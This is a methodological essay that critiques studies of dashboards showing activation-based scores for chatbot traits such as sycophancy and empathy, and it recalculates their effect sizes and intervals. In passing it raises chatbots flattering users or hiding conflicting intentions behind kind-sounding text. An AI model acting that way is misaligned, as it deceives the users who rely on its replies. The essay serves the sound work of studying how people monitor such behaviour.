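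A simpler explanation for many of these errors is that people didn't know the scale. Participants rated each trait from 0 to 10, with one label at each end, and the team converted these ratings to the scale of the scores, so an 8 towards "honest" becomes 0.6. Someone who chose 8 may only have meant that the chatbot would be clearly honest, and had no way of knowing that 0.6 stands for 60% of the highest score the team could produce with prompts written to make a chatbot as honest as possible. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting such coarse ratings may have made predictions look more extreme than they were.

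The correlations support this explanation. For all 15 labels, people who predicted more of a trait tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, which is strong for a prediction made before any conversation took place. Participants evidently had a fairly good mental model of which prompts would make a chatbot more empathetic, and were wrong mainly about how empathetic it would be.

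Underestimating sycophancy is the most worrying error, because it means some people expected an honest chatbot and got one whose score was on the flattery side of zero. But the sycophancy score was one of the team's less reliable ones in 2025, and its sign depends on where zero happens to fall. I would want to see the replies before concluding that these chatbots flattered anyone.

### Two personas and three screens

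In the 2026 experiment, first posted in May and revised in October, Karny and colleagues asked people to rate the traits with the chart in view. They recruited 246 people through Prolific and wrote the system prompts themselves. One prompt created a formal, compliant assistant, and the other created a bold, independent persona willing to play any character. Every participant used both, one in each of two sessions, and the team balanced the order.

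Both sessions followed the same steps. Participants read the system prompt one sentence at a time, then rated six traits from −10 to +10, for example from sycophantic to honest. They chatted with the chatbot for ten minutes about whatever they liked and then rated the six traits again. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. Before the second, the team randomly assigned people to one of three screens:

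- 81 people saw the same list of definitions as before.
- 85 people saw a static sunburst chart, calculated from the system prompt alone.
- 80 people saw a chart that the system recalculated after every turn from the whole conversation so far. It came with a panel that traced a trait's score over time, and with alerts that pointed out the largest change since the previous turn.

To calculate calibration error, the team divides each person's six ratings by 10, so that they run from −1 to 1 like the scores, and takes a root mean square:

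calibration error = √[ (e₁² + e₂² + … + e₆²) / 6 ]

Each e is the rating minus the score for one trait. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Someone who is off by 0.2 on five traits and by 1.0 on the sixth has a calibration error of √(1.2 / 6), or about 0.45, although their average absolute error is only 0.33.

In the first session, the average error was between about 0.6 and 0.7. If all six scores were 0.3 away from zero, someone who answered at random would have an error of roughly 0.65, and someone who rated every trait 0 would have an error of 0.3. If the real scores were about that size, participants would have done better by leaving every slider in the middle.

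After participants chatted with the chatbot, their average error, measured against the scores for the system prompt, rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-play persona. Karny and colleagues conclude that conversation gives people a misleading picture of a chatbot. Another possibility is that the scores measure something other than what people saw, because watching something for ten minutes should normally help a person describe its behaviour.

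### What the charts changed

The team compared people's ratings with the scores in four ways. In the last column of the table, a negative d means the updated chart did better than the static one.

| When people rated the traits | Scores used as the answer key | Any chart against none | Updated against static chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | System prompt | d = −0.49 | Not significant |
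| After the chat | System prompt | d = −0.34 | Not significant |
| After the chat | Last turn | d = −0.35 | Not significant |
| After the chat | Average over all turns | d = −0.36 | d = −0.32 |

Karny and colleagues give most weight to the last row because they had asked people to judge the whole conversation. The two values in that row imply an effect of about −0.2 for the static chart and −0.5 for the updated one. The advantage of the updated chart over the static one is less certain than the advantage of having any chart. It appeared in one of four comparisons (p = .037), and the team hadn't preregistered the study by publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data.

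The benefit was concentrated in the role-play persona (p = .024 for the difference between personas). The team attributes this to the persona's more variable behaviour, which would make a display that tracks it more useful. In simulated conversations, a message designed to bring out a trait moved the scores by an average of 0.25 for the role-play persona and 0.23 for the assistant, a very small difference that gives this explanation weak support. The role-play prompt may instead have been harder to interpret, since an instruction to play any character doesn't specify how kind or romantic the character will be. The experiment used only one prompt of each type, so it can't show that charts help people more with role-play chatbots in general.

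Among people without a chart, the average self-rating of predictive ability rose by 0.41 points on a 7-point scale over the study (p = .046). It did not rise significantly among those with a chart. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that the charts restrained overconfidence, but a significant rise in only one group does not show that the groups differed. Trust also rose significantly only among people without a chart, whereas in the 2025 experiment the people who saw the chart ended up with more trust.

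The results don't fully support Pataranutaporn's statement to MIT that the updated display makes people significantly better at recognising and anticipating changes in an AI system's behaviour. Recognising changes should help most in describing the chatbot's behaviour at the end of the chat, but for the last turn's scores, the updated chart was not significantly better than a static one. People also made their predictions before the chat, when there were no changes to anticipate.

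### Marking people against the chart

The charts displayed the same scores that served as the answer key. This makes the results hard to interpret, because people who agree with the chart get a low calibration error whether or not the chart is right. Suppose a chatbot constantly contradicts its users but is wrongly given a high sycophancy score. People who believe the chart will rate the chatbot as sycophantic and get a low calibration error, while people without a chart will notice that it keeps disagreeing with them, rate it as honest and get a high error.

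The problem is most obvious in the ratings before the chat, where the charts had their largest effect. People in the two chart groups filled in the form beside the sunburst, which showed the exact scores in the answer key. Because the team had written the prompts, everyone with the same persona had the same six correct answers. The d of −0.49 therefore depends on only 12 scores, six for each persona, and an error in any of them would affect half the participants.

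Karny and colleagues reply that the task required more than reading off a display, because people had to combine what they had seen throughout the chat into one judgement afterwards. This is true of the comparison with the average over all turns, which neither chart displayed, so nobody could copy it directly.

Other results also count against the idea that people simply copied the chart. If everyone had copied the chart before the chat, calibration error would have dropped almost to zero. Judging by the spread of errors in the first session, a d of −0.49 corresponds to a drop of only about 0.08, from roughly 0.6. Many people evidently looked at the chart and then largely followed their own judgement. Copying would also have given the updated chart its clearest advantage on the last turn's scores, which it showed when the chat ended, but it had no significant advantage there.

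But people can combine the chart's readings over a conversation without learning anything about the chatbot. Someone who remembers that the empathy wedge was short most of the time can estimate the average empathy score quite well, even if they ignored the replies. The instruction to "rate the activation level" of each trait encouraged this. People with a chart had been looking at that level as a percentage for ten minutes, while people without one had to guess what the phrase meant.

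The team also measured sign accuracy, the share of traits for which a person's rating falls on the same side of zero as the score, regardless of the trait's strength. It was about 52% in the first session, close to chance, and the charts made no significant difference to it in the second (p = .67). If the scores are right, people who had chatted with a bot for ten minutes could barely tell whether it was closer to toxic or respectful, and a chart labeled with those words didn't measurably help.

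One explanation for both results is that the charts led people to give less extreme ratings. Suppose the empathy score is −0.1. A person without a chart finds the chatbot kind and rates it +0.7, an error of 0.8. A person with a chart also finds it kind but has noticed that most of the wedges are short, so rates it +0.4, an error of 0.5. The second person has the better calibration error, but both believe the same thing about the chatbot and have the sign wrong. The team could check this explanation by comparing how far from zero the ratings were in each group. If the ratings with a chart were only closer to zero, then people learned about the scale from the charts.

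### The participant who thought the chatbot was kind

The paper describes a participant, P224, whose chatbot wrote replies that sounded kind. P224 rated the chatbot as empathetic, but its empathy score was negative, so the rating counted as a mistake under the study's scoring.

A chatbot can produce sympathetic phrases while its activations look more like those behind cold replies, and a displayed score that revealed this would be useful. Karny and colleagues raise the possibility that a chatbot might behave one way while concealing conflicting intentions. A dashboard is meant to help users who would miss this because they rely only on the text.

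The case for P224 is stronger because of how the team made the score. They built the empathy direction using GPT-4.1-mini's judgments of how empathetic the chatbot's replies were. GPT-4.1-mini saw only the text, so in this method an empathetic reply is one that reads as empathetic. A person who reads the replies and finds them kind is applying the same standard more directly. In the final question, the team also asked P224 to rate the traits after observing the conversation, and a conversation consists of replies. If the activations behind kind replies get a negative score, the most likely explanation is that the score is wrong, perhaps because its zero is in the wrong place.

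P224 may also have misread the chatbot, for example by taking politeness for empathy. Neither one person's opinion nor one score can settle whether the chatbot was empathetic. The team could have asked several people who had not seen the scores to read the transcript and rate the chatbot's empathy. If most of them agreed with P224, the study would have counted a correct belief as an error.

### Checking scores against instructions and against behaviour

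Karny and colleagues tested their scores mainly by comparing them with the trait levels requested in system prompts. In 2025, they had a language model write prompts to express each trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the scores explained by a straight-line relationship with the intended levels. An R² of 1 means the scores fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship with the intended levels.

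| Trait | R² in 2025 | R² in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 to 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 | Not included |
| Romantic, robotic | Not included | 0.95 and 0.93 |
| Sophistication | Not included | 0.90 |

The 2025 figure for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, is low enough to cast doubt on part of the main result. About two thirds of the variation in the hallucination score was unrelated to how much hallucination the prompt asked for, yet the finding that people overestimated how factual their chatbots would be depends on the score being correct. One participant's experience suggests that the score was still of some use. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise them, and then received false information from it.

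The 2026 test was more thorough, with ten levels and 100 prompts per trait. The first directions for toxicity and sycophancy validated poorly, so the team generated five times as many replies and used a stronger model to judge them. The improvement for sycophancy is therefore probably real. But the lowest R² rose from 0.34 to 0.90 partly because the team left out hallucination. The team also used these R² values to choose which layer to read, and took half of the test questions from the set used to build the directions. Both choices tend to make the results look somewhat better than they would on new material.

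Even a perfect R² here would show only that the scores track the prompt's instructions. Like TalkTuner's probes, a score might respond to vocabulary alone, in this case words about flattery in the prompt, whether or not the chatbot then flatters anyone. The human check has the same limit, since the three raters judged the instructions and not the chatbot's replies. A high R² across ten very different levels is also little evidence that the scores can detect small differences, and during a conversation with a single persona, the scores move over a much narrower range than they did in the test.

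In the simulated conversations, messages designed to bring out empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66, but messages designed to bring out sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. That small increase may be accurate because the chatbot refused to flatter, or the score may have failed to register flattery that did occur. Reading the replies would show which happened, and this matters because the display is supposed to warn people about flattery.

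*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) shows one way to do such a check. It measures a trait by projecting the activations, by having a language model rate the replies, and by recording what the tested model chose to do. In the Dictator Game, for example, where one player decides how to divide a sum of money, the choice is the amount the model shares. For sycophancy, researchers could have users make plainly false statements and count how often the chatbot agrees. A score that rises with the number of false statements the chatbot accepts would be a much better answer key.

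A score can also track a trait without measuring what causes it. Karny and colleagues describe their directions as causing a trait to be expressed, but subtracting two averages can't establish this. Researchers have to push the activations along the direction and see whether the replies change, as Chen and colleagues did with TalkTuner. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found that directions for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, worked well as probes but were weaker at changing behaviour. Such a direction could still measure the trait well, but users would be wrong to think that the wedge on the chart shows what causes the reply.

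Researchers could still check participants' ratings in the 2026 experiment against a second standard. The team logged the scores after every message in all three groups, and if it also kept the transcripts, people who have never seen a chart could read them and rate the six traits. Comparing participants' ratings with these new ones would show whether the charts improved people's beliefs about how the chatbot behaved or only taught them the displayed scores, which calibration error can't distinguish. In the first case, the charts would have brought participants' ratings closer to the independent readers' ratings, rather than only to the scores.

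## Calculating and reading the size of an effect

In the 2025 experiment, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot about half a point more, on a 7-point scale, than people who had not. Karny and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.46 (p = .042). Readers can recalculate the effect size from the numbers in the paper and use its other numbers to interpret the result, which is weak evidence that the chart raised trust.

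### The trust result, calculated twice

For two separate groups, Cohen's d is the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of both groups and gives the larger one slightly more weight. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, writes it as d_s to distinguish it from other versions of d:

d_s = (M₁ − M₂) / SD_pooled

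SD_pooled = √[ ((n₁ − 1) × SD₁² + (n₂ − 1) × SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

The 42 people with the chart had an average trust of 5.60 and a standard deviation of 0.91. The 38 people without it had an average of 5.13 and a standard deviation of 1.10. The pooled standard deviation is therefore √[ (41 × 0.91² + 37 × 1.10²) / 78 ], or 1.00, and d_s = 0.47 / 1.00 = 0.47.

The same effect size follows from the t-value, which is the difference between the means divided by its standard error:

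d_s = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = 2.065 × √(1/42 + 1/38) = 0.46

The two answers differ by 0.01 only because the paper rounds its means. When a paper gives only the total number of participants, N, and the groups are about the same size, 2t / √N is a close enough estimate of d. These formulas are useful because many papers report t-values without standard deviations. If the two calculations differ by much more than rounding can explain, the paper probably contains a misprint or uses another version of d.

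A rough 95% confidence interval needs the standard error of d:

standard error ≈ √[ 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + d² / (2 × (n₁ + n₂)) ]

The standard error here is 0.23, so the effect size plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.02 to 0.91 standard deviations. Because the standard deviation is almost exactly one point, the interval in scale points is nearly the same. The data are therefore compatible with both a difference too small to matter and one of nearly a whole point.

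Lakens also gives a correction for small samples, in which d tends to be slightly too large. Multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9) gives Hedges' g. This lowers the estimate by about 1% with 80 people in total, and by about 4% with two groups of ten.

Lakens describes the common language effect size for readers who don't think in standard deviations. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other. If the trust ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a person with the chart would have higher trust than a person without it about 63% of the time. If the chart had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

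### Trust was already higher before the chart appeared

Participants also rated their trust after writing their first prompt, before anyone had seen a chart. Karny and colleagues report the t-values for this earlier rating and for the change between the two ratings, so the same formula works for all three. In the table, positive numbers mean more trust, or a larger increase, in the chart group.

| Comparison between the groups | t | d | 95% confidence interval | p |
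|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the chart | 1.314 | 0.29 | −0.15 to 0.74 | .193 |
| Trust after the chat | 2.065 | 0.46 | 0.02 to 0.91 | .042 |
| Change in trust | 0.782 | 0.18 | −0.26 to 0.61 | .437 |

More than half of the final difference may have existed before the chart could have had any effect. The d for the change is less than half the published one, and its interval comfortably includes zero. (It divides by the spread of people's changes, not the spread of their ratings, so the three values of d don't have to add up.)

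Karny and colleagues reason that they can attribute later differences to the experiment because the groups had no significant differences at the start. But a p-value of .193 means only that chance could easily have produced the starting gap, not that the two groups were equal. That was already clear, because the team had assigned people at random. The gap still matters, since people who start out more trusting will tend to end up more trusting.

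The paper also says that the groups had "similar trajectories of trust development but arrived at different endpoints". If trust changed by the same amount in both groups, they could end at different levels only if they started at different levels. People with the chart did trust the chatbot more afterwards, but the abstract's claim that the chart raised trust needs evidence that the chart changed trust more than the list of definitions did.

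Comparing changes usually overcorrects, because it subtracts the whole initial gap even though extreme first ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. It is better to adjust the final ratings for the first ones, as the same team did in 2026 with calibration error. If trust ratings were about as spread out before the chat as after it, the published t-values imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the two ratings. The adjustment would then remove half of the initial gap and leave a difference of about 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.7 and a p-value of around .10. This is a reconstruction, and the team could calculate the exact result in a few minutes.

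### What ten comparisons do to p = .042

The trust result comes from a table of ten comparisons between the groups, and it is the only significant one. If the chart had no effect on anything, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of coming out significant. For ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

and the chance that the smallest of the ten p-values is .042 or lower is 1 − 0.958¹⁰, or 35%. A result like this one would therefore turn up in about a third of such studies of a useless chart.

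The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, here turning .042 into .42. This is too harsh, because three of the ten comparisons use ratings from before the chart appeared, which the chart could not have affected, and another three are changes calculated from ratings already in the table. That leaves four final ratings: trust, satisfaction and two kinds of confidence in predicting the chatbot. Correcting for four gives a p-value of .17. But the team also compared the number of messages, the number of prompts and the traits of the finished chatbots, so correcting for only four is lenient.

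Researchers don't need to correct for multiple comparisons if they name one main outcome before they collect the data, because only one test can then produce a false alarm that counts. In the 2026 experiment, Karny and colleagues named calibration error against the average score as their main outcome and treated the other three comparisons as secondary. But without a preregistered plan, readers can't know whether the team chose it before or after seeing that this was the comparison in which the updated chart beat the static one. The p-value of .037 stands if they chose it before, but if they chose it after, it should be multiplied by four, which gives .15.

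### Rough intervals for the 2026 experiment

The standard-error formula also applies to the 2026 experiment, which had groups of 81 (no chart), 85 (static chart) and 80 (updated chart). The table adds intervals to the results for calibration error measured against the average score. The first two values of d come from the paper, and the third follows from them.

| Comparison | d | Rough 95% confidence interval |
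|---|---|---|
| Any chart against none | −0.36 | −0.63 to −0.09 |
| Updated chart against static chart | −0.32 | −0.63 to −0.01 |
| Static chart against none | about −0.20 | −0.50 to 0.10 |

The intervals are approximate because the team adjusted for people's errors in the baseline session, which can make the true intervals somewhat narrower. Even so, the intervals in the top two rows both run from a negligible improvement to a fairly large one. The upper limit for the updated chart is so close to zero that removing a few participants could move it across zero.

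According to the abstract, both kinds of chart improved people's performance, with d = −0.36. That number pools the 165 people who had either chart, and the pooled group can differ from the group with no chart even if only one kind of chart helped. On the main outcome, the static chart's advantage over no chart is small enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence for the static chart is stronger in the ratings people made before the chat, when both chart groups saw the same thing because the updated chart had not yet changed.

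### A significant rise in only one group

Karny and colleagues (2026) base their claim that the charts restrained overconfidence on a rise in self-rated predictive ability that was significant only among people without a chart (0.41 points, p = .046). They report no test of whether that rise was larger than the change in the chart groups.

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern's 2006 paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*, gives an example in which one study estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error. The first result is statistically significant and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the two results are compatible.

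The same arithmetic applies to the charts. Among the 81 people without charts, a confidence rise of 0.41 points with p = .046 implies a standard error of about 0.20. If the 165 people with charts also became more confident, by 0.25 points, and their changes were equally spread out, their standard error would be 0.14 and their p-value about .08. The paper would then correctly describe their rise as not significant. The difference between the groups would be 0.16 points, with a standard error of 0.25 and p = .52. For the groups to differ significantly, average confidence among people with charts would have had to fall slightly.

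The charts may still have restrained overconfidence. The team could test this with one line of analysis that directly compares the changes in the two groups. They ran that kind of test when they asked whether the charts helped more with the role-play persona than with the assistant, so their p-value of .024 for that question means what it appears to mean.

### Paired ratings use a different d

When the same person gives two ratings, researchers can subtract one from the other and work with the differences. The effect size for paired data is usually d_z:

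d_z = average difference / standard deviation of the differences = t / √n

Recomputing d as t / √n is a quick way to check published results. In 2025, Karny and colleagues compared 80 people's predictions of 15 trait labels with the scores. For "empathetic", t is 6.642, and 6.642 / √80 is 0.743, which matches the d in the paper. For "respectful", t is −2.615, so d should be −0.29, but the paper gives −0.169. That is the correct value for "discouraging", so somebody probably copied it into the wrong place. The other 14 values are consistent with their t values. The mistake doesn't change any conclusion, but a researcher who combined results from several studies would carry it forward.

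The check also shows that these values are all d_z. The paper calls both the error for "serious" (−1.82) and the difference in trust (0.46) "Cohen's d", but the first is divided by the spread of differences within people and the second by the spread between people, so it would be wrong to conclude that the first effect is four times the size of the second.

How far d_z departs from d_s depends on the correlation, r, between people's two ratings. If both sets of ratings have the same standard deviation,

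d_z = d_s / √(2 × (1 − r))

Suppose a dashboard raises average trust by half a point and the standard deviation is one point with either interface.

| Correlation between the two ratings | Standard deviation of the differences | d_s | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.58 |

Average trust in the chatbot rises by half a point in every row, but d_z is large in the last row because nearly everyone's rating rises by a similar amount, which also makes the effect easy to detect. d_z is therefore the right input for planning another study with paired ratings, but a poor way to compare the result with a study that used separate groups.

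Very small studies can produce extreme values of either d_s or d_z. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), which evaluates an AI system that helps people write prompts, reports both for the same data. For the completeness of the prompts, d_s is 9.69 and d_z is 5.38. For mental workload, they are −2.60 and −3.95. The paper sensibly relies more on how consistently people changed in the same direction. It also reports the gain in completeness in percentage points, with an interval from 41 to 57, which is much easier to understand than either effect size.

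Since all these quantities are called "Cohen's d", *A Bayesian Approach to Estimating Effect Sizes in Educational Research* (2025) recommends always adding the subscript and printing the formula. Researchers with paired data can also report d_av, which divides the average difference by the average of the two standard deviations and is closer to the effect size a study with separate groups would find. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a paper on how people associate words with colours, reports both d_z and d_av where possible.

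### An explanation beside every chart

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, report d_z correctly and give enough detail to show how much a single effect size can leave out. In their preregistered study, 128 people saw seven charts that explain an AI model's predictions, such as a heatmap marking where a circuit board may have a defect. Participants rated every chart twice, once on its own and once with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Half saw the explanations in the first round and half in the second. After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood how the AI model worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

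| | Self-rated understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average change with explanations | +0.35 | +0.26 |
| Standard deviation of the change | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| d_z | 0.469 | 0.387 |
| Approximate d_av | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| People whose average rose | 71 | 72 |
| People whose average stayed the same | 24 | 30 |
| People whose average fell | 33 | 26 |

The d_av values are lower because the ratings of individual charts varied more than people's average changes did. 0.27 is a fairer figure than 0.387 to compare with the MIT trust result, although the comparison is still approximate.

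The median change was 0.143 points for both outcomes. Each person's average came from seven charts, so this is equivalent to raising one rating by one point. For understanding, the mean change was more than twice the median because some people's ratings rose a great deal, many of whom had given low ratings without an explanation. About a quarter of participants rated their understanding lower with the explanations than without them. A reader who saw only d_z = 0.469 might wrongly assume that the typical participant had gained noticeably.

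Truss and colleagues also analysed only the first round, which turns the study into a comparison of separate groups. Self-rated understanding was still 0.35 points higher with explanations (p = .004), but the difference in trust shrank to 0.10 points (p = .40, interval −0.13 to 0.32). They point out that this analysis discards half the data and that its interval still includes the main estimate of 0.26, so it doesn't contradict the main result. But it leaves open whether people trusted the predictions more mainly because they could compare the two versions, whereas real users normally see only one.

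The time people spent on the page makes it unclear what the ratings measured. The explanation of the circuit board is nearly 200 words long, which takes most adults close to a minute to read. The median time on that page was 14.8 seconds with the explanation and 16.0 seconds without it, including the time spent answering the questions. At least half of the visits with the explanation were too short for a careful reading, yet this chart had the largest gain in self-rated understanding of the seven, 0.53 points. Some people may have skimmed the text and found the one sentence they needed. Others may have felt better informed just because an explanation was there, as Eiband's volunteers did with text that told them nothing. In an earlier sample of 63 people, explanations by an older model nearly doubled the typical time on a page, so the short visits may be specific to the main sample.

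The study also handles comparisons between results well. Explanations significantly raised trust for six of the seven charts but not for one about predicting people's jobs (p = .072). The team tested whether the effect differed between charts and found no sign that it did (p = .50), so the one nonsignificant result is not good evidence that explanations don't work for that kind of chart. When they looked for kinds of people who benefited more, they corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results. Frequent AI users appeared to gain more understanding (p = .020), but the corrected value was .054, so the team did not count it as a finding.

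### Ranks instead of averages

A mean treats the step from 3 to 4 on a rating scale as equal to the step from 6 to 7, but the two may not be equal. Ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. In the 2025 MIT experiment, satisfaction averaged around 6 out of 7 in both groups, which left little room for a chart to raise it. Rank-based measures avoid the first problem because they consider only which of two ratings is higher, but they can't recover differences hidden by the scale's upper limit.

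Cliff's delta compares every person in one group with every person in the other:

δ = (pairs in which the first group's rating is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / all pairs

Suppose three people with a dashboard rate their trust as 5, 6 and 7, and three people without one rate it as 4, 6 and 6. Pairing each person in one group with each person in the other gives nine pairs. The person with the dashboard gives the higher rating in five, the lower rating in two and the same rating in two. Cliff's delta is (5 − 2) / 9, or 0.33. It can range from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither group tends to give higher ratings.

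Lincroft and colleagues used delta for the PatchLens study, where people rated the mental demand of their tool from 0 to 10. The median was 7 for PatchLens and 8 for Transformer Explainer. Delta was −0.38, with an interval from −0.61 to −0.12. If one person were picked at random from each group, the PatchLens user would report lower demand more often than higher demand, by 38 percentage points. The difference came mainly from people who found their tool fairly easy. Ten of the 32 PatchLens users gave a rating below 7, compared with 2 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users.

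For paired ratings, the usual rank-based test is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It sets aside people who didn't change, ranks everyone else by the size of their change, and adds up the ranks separately for rises and falls. The matching effect size is the rank-biserial correlation:

r = (sum of ranks for rises − sum of ranks for falls) / sum of all ranks

In the study of AI-written explanations, 104 people's self-rated understanding changed, so the ranks from 1 to 104 add up to 5,460. The paper reports a test statistic of 1,126.5, which in the software the team used is the smaller of the rank sums for rises and falls. The rises therefore account for the other 4,333.5, and r = (4,333.5 − 1,126.5) / 5,460 = 0.59. The same calculation for trust gives 0.51. These values are larger than d_z for the same data, but the two measures use different scales. r also leaves out people whose ratings stayed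 the same, so a report that gives r should include the number of people left out.

### What size would matter

Many papers describe an effect as small, medium or large when d is near 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, respectively. Karny and colleagues call their trust result "small-to-medium" on this basis. Lakens considers these benchmarks arbitrary and advises researchers to compare an effect with others in the literature and explain its practical consequences. An intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter a great deal even if its d were only 0.1.

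Plain units make practical consequences easier to judge. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) notes that a raw difference is meaningful when everyone knows the scale, as with metres or kilos, and that d is most useful when the units mean little outside one study. Test questions are closer to a familiar scale, so a teacher choosing between PatchLens and Transformer Explainer learns more from "about one question in 13" than from the equivalent d of roughly −0.4.

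Calibration error is an unfamiliar unit, but it can be converted to points on the slider participants used, which ran from −10 to +10. Based on the spread of errors in the 2026 experiment, one standard deviation was about 1.6 points. A d of −0.36 is therefore a reduction of about 0.6 points, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.15 points to 1 point. People's typical error was more than 6 points without a chart and still close to 6 with one. A reduction of this size seems unlikely to change whether someone believes a chatbot's praise.

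A null result can also look different in plain units. In the 2025 experiment, people with the chart wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts and people without it wrote 1.58, a difference the paper describes as negligible. The interval for that difference runs from 0.4 fewer prompts to 0.5 more. Half a prompt more per person would be an increase of about a third over the control group, which might please a designer very much. The data neither show nor rule out an effect that large.

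A team planning a dashboard study should decide on the smallest worthwhile effect before it sees any data, based on how much screen space and effort the dashboard takes. A small panel that people can ignore might be worthwhile if two more people in a hundred noticed that a chatbot was agreeing with a false statement. A dashboard that fills half the screen and needs a tutorial would need a much larger effect. The team should then compare the whole confidence interval with that threshold. If the interval lies entirely above it, the dashboard is worth having. If the interval lies entirely below it, the team can stop, even if the effect is statistically significant. The confidence interval for the 2026 calibration result would include most reasonable thresholds.

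More trust isn't always better, so a study can instead measure how much trust responds to something that should change it, such as accuracy. In Papenmeier's study of tweets, people who saw no highlights trusted a classifier that was right 97% of the time only 0.4 points more than one that was right 76% of the time. A dashboard team could make the same comparison by giving some participants a worse chatbot. If adding a chart raised trust as much as replacing the worse chatbot with the better one, the team would have reason to worry about the chart.

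## What a small first study can and cannot show

Once a team has decided how large an effect would matter, it needs enough participants to detect it. Most first studies of a new interface have too few; the TalkTuner study, for example, had 19. A study that small can teach designers a lot about how people might react to a dashboard, but it gives only a vague idea of how common or strong those reactions are.

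### The case for small studies

Designers have long given a few people something unfinished to see what they do with it. In the late 1990s William Gaver and two colleagues gave packs of postcards, maps and disposable cameras to older people in three European communities, and used what they returned as inspiration for new designs. In 2003 Hilary Hutchinson and others described a similar method that used working technology, in which they installed simple communication devices in family homes. Chen and colleagues cite both papers for their design probe, which only needed to be "approximately correct".

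TalkTuner did well as a design probe. The team had not expected the type of bias behind the two days missing from the Maldives trip, so they could hardly have written a question about it in advance. The same participant, a man who had not mentioned his gender, kept getting suggestions for dresses while the system classified him as a woman. The classification was wrong, but it accurately reflected how the chatbot was treating him, which Chen and colleagues saw happen several times. He would have been happy with stereotyped advice for men, which complicates the idea that designers should remove all bias.

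Greenberg and Buxton (2008) argue in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)* that testing a new design too rigorously can do harm. Most usability methods are designed to find problems, so they measure a design's drawbacks better than its benefits, and a rough new idea will often score worse than a polished old one. For example, when Guglielmo Marconi tested transatlantic radio in 1901, he heard only three barely audible clicks, which would have counted as a poor result in a usability test. A dashboard has the same disadvantage when compared with a plain chat window, which people already know how to use. If the first version fails because its probes are inaccurate, a later version might still help.

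But Greenberg and Buxton are just as critical of the tests that new designs pass. Researchers often show that their invention beats the old technique in a situation they created to suit it. Greenberg and Buxton call this an existence proof and consider it weak science, because an inventor should be able to find at least one favourable case. TalkTuner's participants asked for a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan, and good answers to all three depend on who is asking. The panel would have been much less useful for a request to fix a spreadsheet formula. Greenberg and Buxton accept existence proofs for really novel ideas, but want researchers to follow them with tests that the idea could fail. They complain that reviewers tend to reject such follow-ups because "it has been done before".

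TalkTuner's user study had a normal number of participants for its field. For *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (2016), Caine examined all 465 papers from the 2014 edition of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Among the 560 user studies that reported a sample size, the most common size was 12 and the median was 18. Seventy percent had fewer than 30 participants. Caine argues that no threshold makes a sample big enough, because each extra participant adds some value, though gradually less, and that reviewers may call a sample "too small" when they have other objections they can't or won't spell out. Still, a common sample size isn't necessarily a sensible one. Caine recommends that researchers planning statistical tests calculate how many people they need, and considers it critical that others repeat the small studies.

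The PatchLens pilot shows how a small study can reveal problems in an interface. Lincroft and colleagues gave an early version to ten philosophy graduate students for two hours. Nine completed a standard usability questionnaire, with scores from 32.5 to 75 out of 100 and an average of 51.9. The team treated the scores as a sign that the interface had problems and did not claim to have measured its usability. The written comments were more useful. Two students had lost confidence in PatchLens after a space at the end of a prompt produced misleading output. The cause was a bug, which a single complaint would have been enough to reveal.

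The word "pilot" has no settled meaning in this field, so readers need to check what a pilot study was for. According to *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* (2026), other fields formally distinguish pilot studies from feasibility studies and have checklists for reporting them, but researchers in human-computer interaction rarely give such definitions.

### From one observation to a proportion

One person's reaction shows that the reaction is possible. If 10% of users would have a particular reaction, the chance that at least one of 19 participants has it is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or 86%. If only 1% of users would have it, the chance is 17%. A small study is therefore likely to reveal common reactions and miss rare ones, even though 1% of a popular chatbot's users can be many people.

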